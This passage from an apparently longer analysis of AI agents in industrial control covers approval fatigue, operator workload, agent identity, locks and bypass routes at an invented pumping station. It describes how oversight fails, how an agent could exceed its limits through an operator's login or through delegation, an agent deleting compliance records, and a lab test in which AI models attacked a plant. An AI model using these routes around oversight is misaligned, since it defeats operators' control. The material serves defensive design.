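The three positions differ on whether an operator can keep up with hundreds of requests from an agent. The question matters most for staged approval, which relies on a person to check every stage.

### Four clocks

Whether a person can keep up depends on how often the agent proposes an action, how fast the process responds, how long the person needs to judge a proposal, and how soon any harm becomes irreversible. The table gives invented values for three actions at the pumping station.

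| | Trimming PIC-12 | Stopping P-101 | Widening an alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes it | Every 5 minutes | Once a fortnight | A few times a year |
| The process responds | Within seconds | Within 20 seconds, if P-102 then fails | Not until the pressure next goes wrong |
| A person needs | 1 minute | 10 minutes, including a look at P-102 | An hour, with an engineer |
| Harm becomes irreversible | After hours at too high a pressure | Within minutes, if low pressure lets dirty water into the main | Perhaps months later, when the alarm stays silent |

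A write that is still waiting for approval can't do any harm, however fast the pressure would respond to it, so comparing the second clock with the third doesn't show that nobody can supervise a fast process. Staged approval depends on whether the operator can get through the requests and whether they are still right when she does. The speed of the process matters more when the agent acts within limits, because a supervisor then has to notice a bad write and stop the agent before the fourth clock runs out.

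### Eight hours of review in every hour

One control loop at one station is easy to supervise. But suppose an agent at a larger plant proposes an adjustment to each of 40 loops every five minutes, or 480 proposals an hour. If each takes a minute to judge, the site would need eight people reviewing constantly, without breaks. A single operator would have to judge one proposal every 7.5 seconds to keep up.

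The general rule is:

hours of review per hour = loops × proposals per loop per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

If the operator can spend half her time on reviews, she can handle 30 proposals an hour, which lets the agent adjust each of the 40 loops once every 80 minutes. This may be often enough for a large tank, but it would lose most of the benefit of an agent that can react every five minutes.

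### What alarm guidance suggests

Control room operators have had a similar problem for decades, because modern control systems make it easy to create more alarms than anyone can answer. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from the two main references, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the equipment users' association guide EEMUA 191. The target is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console. An average of about two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which the operator can't manage effectively.

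The target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. In the trade article *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield, a member of ISA's alarm committee, converts the rates to daily totals and describes about 150 alarms a day as probably acceptable and about 300 as the "maximum manageable".

The agent with 40 loops would make 80 requests in ten minutes, eight times the threshold for a flood. Even 30 requests an hour is five in ten minutes, well into the range the guidance rates as poor. According to an article from Emerson, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote them, rather than on laboratory measurements. The figures here come from the third edition of EEMUA 191, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition.

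Explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 killed two people. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which usually numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident, according to HPOG, an oil and gas group that studies human performance. The usual rate was only slightly above Hollifield's maximum.

Operators can also be overloaded in short bursts when the average alarm rate is low. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, well within the target. Two bursts in that week brought 252 alarms in 70 minutes, and by his rough count operators probably missed 182 of them. An agent could produce the same pattern if it made no requests for hours and then responded to a disturbance by proposing changes to every loop at once. The operator would receive these requests along with the alarms from the same disturbance.

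Alarms are only an analogy for approval requests, though. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response, whereas most of an agent's requests would come when nothing is wrong. An operator has to work out what caused an alarm and how to respond, but a request already proposes an action. She may therefore need much less than ten minutes for a request, but she can also approve it without thinking, which she can't do with an alarm. Under the scheme described earlier, ignoring a request leaves the plant as it was, whereas the problem behind an ignored alarm remains. The alarm targets are a good reason to distrust a plan for 30 approvals an hour, but a site can't use them as its limit for approvals.

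### How well people approve

The largest body of data comes from software developers who use coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The rate had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

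Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

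These figures support a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so part of the decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, because people who click quickly get there sooner. The study is strong evidence that ordinary approval can become nearly worthless, but it doesn't show how fast a careful person's attention fades.

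People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, close to the pace that the agent with 40 loops would force on a single operator.

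The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them should have been refused. Anthropic's study had one bad command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to what a plant operator would face. But an operator knows her plant and is responsible for it, so she may do much better than the people in either study.

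Even with more time, operators could still miss some of an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. At the pumping station, an operator might confirm that 8.2 bar is within range and that both pumps are healthy, but not check the tank level, which makes 8.2 bar the wrong pressure that night.

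The approval prompt can also make a good decision impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A similar prompt for a pump operator would show "Write 840 to register 40012" but not what that would do to the pump.

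Agents can be hard to follow as they work, and many people don't watch them closely. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 40.2% of surveyed software practitioners let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

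Expertise only partly protects people against automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. It also cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, so people can also come to ignore a machine. The pump changeover needed seven writes in about two hours, and two operators could have checked every one. The book therefore overstates the difficulty when it calls approval of each action impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task.

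There seems to be no published study in which plant operators approved or refused an AI agent's commands. The closest experiments are on software that helps control-room staff decide what to do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists a 2025 experiment by Abbas and colleagues, and *Managing the unexpected* (2025), on how operators respond to alarms, cites others. The operators at Yokkaichi spent six months deciding which of a controller's recommendations to enter, but the public accounts don't include the number of bad ones they caught.

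Pilots are more like plant operators than programmers are. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared AI that gives pilots a recommendation with AI that supports their thinking continuously as a situation develops. With continuous support, pilots relied less blindly on recommendations and decided faster. The benefit was fragile when a normal flight became abnormal, and a plant operator would most need the support during that kind of change.

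### Slow processes and agents that wait

Supporters of staged approval can reasonably reply that few plants need 480 decisions an hour from a person. In the air-handling study, warming a chamber by 0.6 °C took about an hour, so a minute's delay for approval would hardly have mattered. At Yokkaichi, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. An agent doing that job would make about eight requests an hour, which would take a person about eight minutes to review.

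They can add that plants rely on automatic safety systems, rather than operators, for fast responses in an emergency. British guidance already limits how much a site can rely on a person's reaction. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that depends on an operator's response as a low-integrity function if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, which corresponds to failing at least one time in ten when needed. If a site claims a larger reduction, HSE treats the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system.

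A similar limit would make sense for approvals. A site that has not measured how well its operators check requests shouldn't assume they catch more than nine in ten harmful ones, and the results from coding suggest a much lower rate.

A site can make the agent wait for approval because software doesn't get impatient. This is the main reason staged approval can work for pump changeovers and other occasional jobs. But for the agent with 40 loops, waiting eases the load on the operator only by delaying changes the plant needs. Safety systems don't solve this problem either, because many bad setpoints don't reach the level that trips them.

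### What waiting costs

Requests start to wait a long time well before reviewing them fills the operator's whole hour. The table assumes that she only reviews requests, that a review takes a minute on average, and that arrivals and review times both vary at random. The average time from request to decision, in minutes, is then 60 ÷ (60 − requests per hour).

| Requests an hour | Share of her time | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over 10 minutes |
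|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | Under 1% |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 14% |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 480 | 800% | The queue grows by 420 requests an hour | Nearly all |

Suppose rising demand changes the right setpoint for PIC-12 by 0.02 bar a minute, and a proposal is useful only while it is within 0.2 bar of the right value. A proposal that starts at the right value is therefore useful for ten minutes. At 30 requests an hour, almost every decision arrives in time, but at 54 requests an hour, more than a third arrive too late.

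Stale approvals also create more work. If the gateway rechecks the plant before each write, as it should, it will reject stale approvals and the agent will have to resubmit those requests. At 54 requests an hour, resubmissions would add about 20, and the operator can't review 74 in an hour. The queue then grows until someone clears it.

The gateway can reduce this problem by deleting lapsed requests before the operator sees them and by replacing an old proposal for a loop with the newest one. It can't recover the savings the plant lost while the request waited. Delay can also be unsafe when the agent is right, for example when it asks for more pressure because a hospital at the end of the main is running short.

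### Ways to reduce the load

The next table applies five remedies to the agent with 40 loops, using invented figures. Without any of them, each hour of the agent's operation requires eight hours of review.

| Remedy | Assumption | Review per hour | What the site gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group actions | 5 plans of 96 moves, 6 minutes each | 30 minutes | A look at each move, and the freedom to react to new readings |
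| Hold points only at irreversible steps | 10 requests, 3 minutes each | 30 minutes | Human approval of the other 470 moves |
| Limit the rate | 30 requests, 1 minute each | 30 minutes | 94% of the adjustments |
| Add a second reviewer | Both people check everything | 16 hours | Staff time |
| AI-prepared summaries | 15 seconds each | 2 hours | Direct sight of the evidence |

People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, against 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections surely reflect a preference rather than a mistake in the plan, so this doesn't show that reviewers find more errors in plans. Approving steps as a group works well for a pump changeover, whose steps belong together, but badly for continuous adjustment, because a plan for the next hour would rely on guessed readings.

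Hold points at irreversible steps save the most time relative to the human oversight they give up, provided that software enforces limits on all other actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its response to a US government consultation, argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. In the same consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

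A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) suggests that sending a reviewer fewer requests can even be safer. Turan assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, and that her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. Most of the agent's 125 actions were difficult cases.

| Requests before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send her | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she sees everything |
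|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result follows almost directly from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says, and nobody has measured the real fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. It is still a useful warning that adding more approvals may do harm.

Someone also has to decide which steps are irreversible, and neither the agent nor another language model should do so alone. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences. When a rule forbade one kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. A plant has far fewer kinds of write command than an office has software tools, so an engineer can list them by hand.

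Standing rules reduce the number of decisions an operator faces only if the people who write them are willing to decide in advance. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, a higher share than participants who were asked about every action. The comparison is rough, because Yan assigned some of these participants after the random assignment had ended and they didn't all see the same requests, but it suggests that a site gains little from an envelope that refers most writes to the operator.

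Rate limits are easy to enforce and work even if every estimate of the operator's attention is wrong. But the agent has to choose which 30 of its 480 proposals to submit, and the operator never sees the rest. A rate limit is therefore a good backstop against a flood of proposals but a poor way to choose which ones deserve attention. Attackers have a reason to cause such a flood, and the *Singapore Consensus* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

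A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each independently catches 60% of harmful requests, together they catch 84%. In Anthropic's data, the automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the human testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16, but they caught six. Adding a person raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the software alone to 89.6%.

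However, in a separate test on 52 real cases of an agent going further than the user wanted, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic traces most of the misses it examined to the reviewer treating a vague instruction or an earlier approval as permission. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves, and changes to an industrial plant fit that description. A second person helps most if they work from different evidence, such as a gauge instead of the agent's screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval, and that people should rotate between tasks before they tire.

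Summaries are the riskiest of these remedies because they save time by hiding detail, but showing everything isn't safe either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a verbose record of an agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small but important errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, as the gateway did at the end of the pump changeover. For plant commands, it would be better to build the summary from the log and live readings, and have the agent explain only its reasons.

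For the agent with 40 loops, the most defensible combination is enforced limits for small reversible moves, a plan for work with several steps, and a hold point before anything the site can't undo. A rate limit should back up all three. This keeps people out of most decisions, so it accepts much of the case for approving limits. If a job produces only a few requests a shift, none of this is necessary because a person can approve each command.

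### The experiment that would settle it

The missing evidence is how well real operators check an agent's requests at different rates. Plants already train operators on simulators, so a company could run the experiment without risk to anyone. Qualified operators would work full shifts on the same simulated plant, with the usual alarms, telephone calls and paperwork. Researchers would randomly assign shifts to five arrangements:

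- The agent advises, and the operator enters every change.
- The operator approves every command, at about 6 an hour.
- The operator approves every command, at about 30 an hour.
- Software enforces limits, and the operator approves only irreversible steps.
- Software enforces limits, and the agent never asks.

The agent would occasionally propose a harmful action that passes the software checks, because only a person could catch it. Researchers would measure how many of these actions reached the simulated plant, how many good proposals the operator refused, how much output the plant lost while waiting for her decisions, and how many ordinary alarms she missed while reviewing.

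The experiment would be large but feasible. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 80 harmful requests in each arrangement to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 80%. If one request in 200 is harmful and the operator sees 30 an hour, each arrangement would need 16,000 requests, or about 67 eight-hour shifts. At 6 an hour, it would need 333 shifts. Researchers could shorten the experiment by making harmful requests more common, but operators would then be more alert than in real work. Researchers would need more shifts if some operators are much better than others.

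If operators caught most harmful requests at 6 an hour and few at 30, a site would know roughly where to set its rate limit. If they missed most even at 6, their approval would add little to the software checks, and a site should keep agents away from any action whose safety depended on that approval. The fourth arrangement matters most for the dispute between the positions. If it let through no more harm than approval of every command, sites would have little reason to ask operators to approve small reversible moves one by one.

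## Who is acting when people and agents share access?

The three positions also disagree about whether a site can tell who sent a command. A named owner can answer for a stage only if the site can trace each write to one actor and nobody can change the same equipment by another route, but many plants meet neither condition.

Suppose the pumping station's log has the entry "OPERATOR1, PIC-12 setpoint, 8.0 to 7.6" at 02:14. The entry would look the same whether the night operator typed the number or it came from an agent running on her workstation, a contractor who knows the password, or a script that an engineer wrote years ago to cut overnight pressure.

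When an agent acts through an operator's login, the system can mistake its writes for the operator's. People who want agents only to advise can cite this as a reason to give them no write access, but a ban on agent writes can also be broken unnoticed through an operator's login. Under staged approval, an owner may have to answer for a write she never saw. The problem is worst for approved limits, because the gateway has to know who is writing before it can choose which limits to apply. An agent restricted to a range of 7.4 to 8.2 bar can exceed it if its writes arrive under the account of an operator who has a wider range.

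### How a command loses its sender

In many control rooms a whole shift works under one login, so the account doesn't show which person acted. Agents can also gain an engineer's access without anyone deciding to grant it. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that an AI tool on a laptop works inside the session of whoever has logged in. In one of its hypothetical cases, an engineer asks an agent to make his laptop faster, and the agent deletes large files that look unused. Some of them are production records that the site needs for compliance reviews, stored on a shared drive he reaches through a remote session. The deletion succeeds because the engineer had permission to delete them. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often such cases occur, but this one requires neither an attacker nor a faulty product.

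The sender's name can disappear again at the gateway, which sends every write to the PLCs over its own open connections. As Morrison notes, Modbus, DNP3 and similar protocols authenticate a command largely by where it comes from on the network. A PLC that accepts writes from the gateway therefore accepts them no matter who requested them.

### Fourteen devices behind one gateway

A laboratory test published in October 2026 shows what an intruder could do with such open connections. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, had AI models attack an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios.

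Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that, in one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the breached perimeter to the control zone and act there. By the alarm guidance's estimate of ten minutes per alarm, an operator could deal with one ordinary alarm in that time. One gateway held live, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so whoever controlled that gateway could reach all 14.

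The testers required their models to stop for human sign-off before any physical action, a rule that a real intruder would not follow. The test therefore provides evidence about speed and reach, but little evidence about what an agent that a site installed for ordinary work would do.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that Booz Allen used two models, declined to name them and called the results preliminary. Without the names, nobody else can repeat the test on the same models. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* adds that the company chose the test's objectives and environment itself, and that only independent replication could show how widely the results apply.

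Some defences did work. In one run, a local setting blocked a remote motor start, as P-101's switch would at the pumping station. Such a setting works whether or not the sender of the command is known.

### Why shared accounts persist

The US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82, 2023) applies authentication to any "user, process, or device". An agent is a process, so a site can authenticate it separately from the person it works for.

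IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, sets requirements that get stricter across four security levels. A site chooses the level it needs for each part of the plant. The table gives some of the requirements for individual components, such as controllers.

| Security level | People | Software and devices | Override and double approval |
|---|---|---|---|
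| 1 | Must identify themselves, but a group may share an identity | No requirement | No requirement |
| 2 | Each person has a unique identity | Must identify themselves, but may share an identity | No requirement |
| 3 | Unique identity, with more than one proof of it | Each has a unique identity | A supervisor can override permissions for a limited time |
| 4 | As level 3 | As level 3 | As level 3, and some critical actions need two approvals |

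A component can therefore comply at level 1 without identifying an agent. At level 2, agents from three vendors may share one identity, and each agent needs its own only at level 3 and above. A site that wants to give agents write access should require a separate identity for each one, whatever level it has chosen for the rest of the plant.

Shared accounts persist partly because operators need immediate access in an emergency. If pressure is climbing, having to log in because the last shift's session has timed out could delay the response. Under IEC 62443, identification should not impede emergency actions, and operator workstations should not lock people out automatically. According to Opsio, a cloud-services vendor, NIST's guidance also treats shared accounts on operator workstations as a common practice.

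Sharing an account worked tolerably well while everyone who used it had to be in the control room, because the shift roster showed who could have typed a command. The roster doesn't list agents or people using the account remotely.

A site could fix this and still keep the shared login for viewing the plant and for emergency stops, as long as it requires a personal badge for approvals and other writes. An agent inside the operator's session can click "approve", but it can't hold her badge to a reader. The badge check fails if she leaves the badge in the reader all shift, so each tap should cover one approval or one write. Contractors need individual accounts as well. Phoenix Contact, an industrial equipment manufacturer, lists an IEC 62443 requirement that service providers have a process for creating and maintaining unique user accounts.

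### An identity that leads to a person

Shared access creates two separate problems: knowing who sent a command (attribution) and keeping legitimate senders from interfering with each other (coordination).

Attributing an action requires each agent to have its own identity, tied to a responsible person. At Microsoft, each agent operation carries a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident that prompted the work and any time limit. Malik and colleagues call this a compound identity. The agent gets only the access that all three parts allow.

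At the pumping station, the operator may set PIC-12 from 7.0 to 8.8 bar and may start pumps. The agent can't start pumps, and it may move the setpoint only between 7.4 and 8.4 bar and only until tonight's task ends at 06:00. If the person on duty were a trainee with a maximum of 8.0 bar, the agent working for him would also be limited to 8.0 bar.

Malik and colleagues report that these checks take an average of 3.2 milliseconds each and that the system refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which is one or two a day at their fleet's 450 daily agent operations. The figures are Microsoft's own and come from data-centre networks. At a pumping station, a wrongly refused trim would be a nuisance, but the operator would need a way to start a pump herself if the gateway refused the agent.

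A verified agent identity shows only which machine sent the command, so Morrison's envelope also names a responsible principal. The principal has to be someone who can stop the agent while it is acting. An engineer who is asleep when the agent writes at 3 a.m. can't do that, although the name would still help investigators. The site should name the person on shift as principal and separately record the engineer who configured the agent.

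Even a complete identity record doesn't show that the agent behaved properly. An agent that follows a malicious instruction in a maintenance report still signs its commands with its own key. Someone who steals that key can also produce records that look correct.

### Five permitted writes to one header

At the pumping station, the town's mains branch from a large pipe called a header, just beyond the control valve, and PIC-12 controls the pressure there. An energy agent and a leakage agent, from different vendors, are both allowed to adjust PIC-12. Both look for the lowest header pressure that still gives the hospital 3.0 bar, relying on a sensor at the hospital that reports every 15 minutes. In this invented case, a pressure change at the header produces an equal change at the hospital.

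| Time | Who writes | Latest hospital reading | PIC-12 setpoint | Actual hospital pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:01 | Energy agent | 2.8 bar | 8.0 to 8.2 bar | 3.0 bar |
| 06:03 | Leakage agent | 2.8 bar | 8.2 to 8.4 bar | 3.2 bar |
| 06:05 | Operator, after a call from the hospital | 2.8 bar | 8.4 to 8.7 bar | 3.5 bar |
| 06:16 | Energy agent | 3.5 bar | 8.7 to 8.2 bar | 3.0 bar |
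| 06:18 | Leakage agent | 3.5 bar | 8.2 to 7.7 bar | 2.5 bar |

The first write solved the problem, but the sensor had not yet reported the change, so the leakage agent and the operator raised the pressure further. At 06:16 the energy agent brought the hospital back to 3.0 bar, but two minutes later the leakage agent repeated the correction, using the same old reading. The hospital ended up with less pressure than it had at the start, even though every write was within its sender's permissions.

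The log records the right sender all five times, so better attribution would have made the investigation easier but wouldn't have prevented anything. The rule that an operator's write ends an agent's stage would have blocked the last two writes. It would still have left the header at 8.7 bar, because the operator didn't know that two agents had just acted on the reading she was looking at.

### A common lock

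Coordination requires a lock that covers people, scripts and agents alike. Anyone who wants to change the header's pressure first has to obtain its lock from the gateway, and only one actor can hold it at a time. When the energy agent takes the lock at 06:01, the gateway records four things:

- **Owner:** the energy agent, in one identified session, working for the operator on shift.
- **Scope:** everything that moves the header's pressure, including PIC-12's setpoint and mode and both pumps.
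- **Expiry:** 06:20, five minutes after the next hospital reading.
- **Override:** the operator can take the lock at any moment without the agent's consent.

At 06:03 the gateway rejects the leakage agent's write and returns the name of the lock holder. When the operator opens PIC-12 at 06:05, she sees that the energy agent raised the setpoint four minutes ago and that the next hospital reading is due at 06:15. She can still take the lock and act, but if she waits, the reading will show 3.0 bar.

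An engineer has to choose the lock's scope carefully. If the lock covered only PIC-12's setpoint, the leakage agent could still disturb the header by stopping a pump. If it covered the whole station, a harmless change to a tank-level alarm would have to wait for the lock to be released. The best grouping is by physical effect, which may not match how the control system organises its tags.

Scripts are easy to forget, but if an old one resets PIC-12 to 8.0 bar at 06:00 every morning without acquiring the lock, it will overwrite whatever the holder has done. Safety trips and interlocks must operate regardless of the lock. The lock does not protect a fitter, who still needs his own physical lock on the breaker.

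The Advanced Photon Source already has part of such a system. Its accelerator software uses "run-control" variables to show that a process is modifying hardware and to prevent new automated processes from starting. Du and colleagues recommend further guards in the agent software, because one agent can make several tool calls in parallel. Those calls could conflict with each other, so the lock has to identify the task as well as the agent.

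Locks can also fail in ways that permissions don't. If a lock's holder crashes, the lock expires and frees the equipment, but a write the holder sent earlier may still be in a queue. So the gateway has to check the lock when it sends each write, as it does with single-use authority. Two agents can also block each other if one holds the header's lock, the other holds the tank's, and each needs both. The simplest remedy is for each agent to request all the locks for a stage together and receive either all of them or none.

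### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the operator approves a plan in which a planning agent raises PIC-12 to 8.2 bar. The planning agent can't write to the gateway, so it asks a second agent to make the change and says that the operator has approved it. The second agent's only evidence of that approval is the planning agent's message. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully deal with the trust problems that arise when one agent's output feeds another.

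An approval given to one agent should not pass to another unless the approver said so. The approver chose the first agent with its record and limits in mind, and the second may have a different model, vendor and history. Morrison's draft similarly requires the principal to issue the grant, so a message from the planning agent wouldn't count as one.

An agent can also change an approval when passing it on. The operator may approve 8.2 bar "if both pumps are running", and the planning agent may shorten this to "8.2 bar approved". The gateway should therefore read the original approval and ignore any agent's account of it. Du and colleagues likewise write that a remembered approval must not replace the authorisation record.

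Delegation can also increase what an agent is able to do. If the planning agent may only trim PIC-12 but can ask a maintenance agent to start P-102, it has in effect gained permission to start that pump. Security engineers call the maintenance agent in this case a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Microsoft's rule of allowing only what every party may do could extend to the whole chain of agents. The gateway would then block the request to start P-102, because the planning agent isn't allowed to start it.

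That extension creates a problem for companies that split work between agents so that the one reading outside documents has no write access. If the chain can do only what the member with the least access can do, no plan from that agent could ever lead to a write. The operator can solve this by naming both agents in her approval, one to plan and the other to carry out a specific command. The second agent then acts on her authority, not the planner's. Its permission should end when hers does, and revoking the task should revoke both agents' access.

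Responsibility shouldn't pass to the agents either. The operator answers for the approval she gave, and the company answers for letting two agents work together. If one agent starts several copies of itself, each copy needs a separate session identity, or the log will show one agent apparently writing two values at once.

### Other routes to the same valve

Identity checks and locks work only for commands that go through the gateway. At the pumping station, an engineer's laptop with PLC programming software, a vendor's remote support connection, or an agent that sends Modbus commands directly can bypass it. A person can also bypass it by using the panel beside the pump, but only on site.

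Sites need some of these routes. Du and colleagues describe low-level device access as a useful "escape hatch" for diagnosis and setup, but advise against making it agents' normal interface. Microsoft bars agents and automated workflows from connecting directly to network devices, and allows people to do so only through an emergency "break-glass" procedure. The pumping station could use the same rule. Opening the emergency route would alert the supervisor and suspend every agent's write access, so that no agent responds to changes it can't explain.

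Sending every write through one gateway also makes that gateway a more attractive target, as Booz Allen's 14 open sessions suggest. This is a serious drawback, but the gateway at most such plants already has those connections. The site can limit the damage by running the permission check on a separate machine, closing unneeded connections, and keeping the gateway from reaching the safety system. Without these changes, adding an agent would give another piece of software access to an existing weak point.

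### The cost of changing an old plant

Old plants may not be able to adopt all this soon or cheaply. The U.S. Army's *Huntsville Center expertise identifies, prioritizes operational technology risks* describes an inventory of nearly 10,000 devices in Army Reserve buildings, intended to guide replacement and modernisation over the next 5 to 20 years. According to the Army, much of the equipment can't meet current security standards, and in many cases it can't be adequately secured. These are building systems such as heating and fire alarms, not chemical plants, but both have the problem of decades-old equipment that still works.

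A site can start with a single guarded write route. The PLC doesn't need to identify the sender of a command if only one machine can send it commands. An industrial firewall in front of the PLC can block write messages from every source except the gateway, while still letting other computers read. The gateway can then check identities and locks. The site can keep the old PLC until it is due for replacement.

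This removes the routes an agent is most likely to take by accident, but it doesn't make Modbus secure. Access still depends on network position rather than verified identity, so someone who can imitate the gateway or plug a cable into the PLC can write to it.

The reply is less convincing about time than about cost, because a site has to find its write routes before it can close them. The Army awarded its first inventory contracts in fiscal year 2021, and assessments for the National Guard were still under way in July 2026. One pumping station is a far smaller job, and finding and closing its write routes is worth doing even if the site doesn't use an agent. Help Net Security reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing pressure loss and flooding, though nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

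Until a site has closed or guarded those routes, its agents should only advise, preferably using data sent out over a one-way link. Neither staged approval nor approved limits can work reliably where an agent can write under someone else's name.

### What an audit would have to show

An auditor should be able to pick any write, such as the one at 02:14, and trace it to its sender, its approval and the person responsible. Morrison's draft includes an audit record for this purpose and requires the site to declare how long it will keep the record. If a person had to decide on the action, the site must keep evidence of that decision for at least as long.

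Besides tracing log entries, the auditor has to check changes recorded at the plant against the log, because a write that bypassed the gateway has no entry. An engineer could add a counter to the PLC program that goes up by one whenever PIC-12's setpoint changes. If the counter rose by 212 in a month and the gateway logged 209 changes, three changes bypassed the gateway.

The auditor should also try to break the rules, on equipment that is out of service or with harmless values.

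| Test | Result the site needs |
|---|---|
| Send a write from a laptop on the plant network | The firewall blocks it and raises an alert |
| Send an agent's write with no responsible person | The gateway refuses it |
| Have an agent click "approve" in an operator's session | Nothing happens without her badge |
| Have a second agent and a script write to locked equipment | The gateway refuses both and names the lock's owner |
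| Have the operator take the lock from an agent | She gets it at once, and the agent's queued writes lapse |
| Pass one agent's approval to another | The gateway refuses the second agent |
| Revoke an agent's permission during a task | New writes stop within the time the site has declared |

Some of the evidence should come from outside the gateway, because someone who controlled the gateway could falsify both the log and the operator's screen. Eurasia Review recommends that manufacturers keep independent production measurements, so that customers can trust a batch even after an intrusion. The pumping station could fit the header with a separate pressure recorder that the gateway can't write to. If the recorder shows a drop at 02:14 and the log shows no change in setpoint, pump or valve, the auditor has found either a burst main or an actor the site's staff don't know about.
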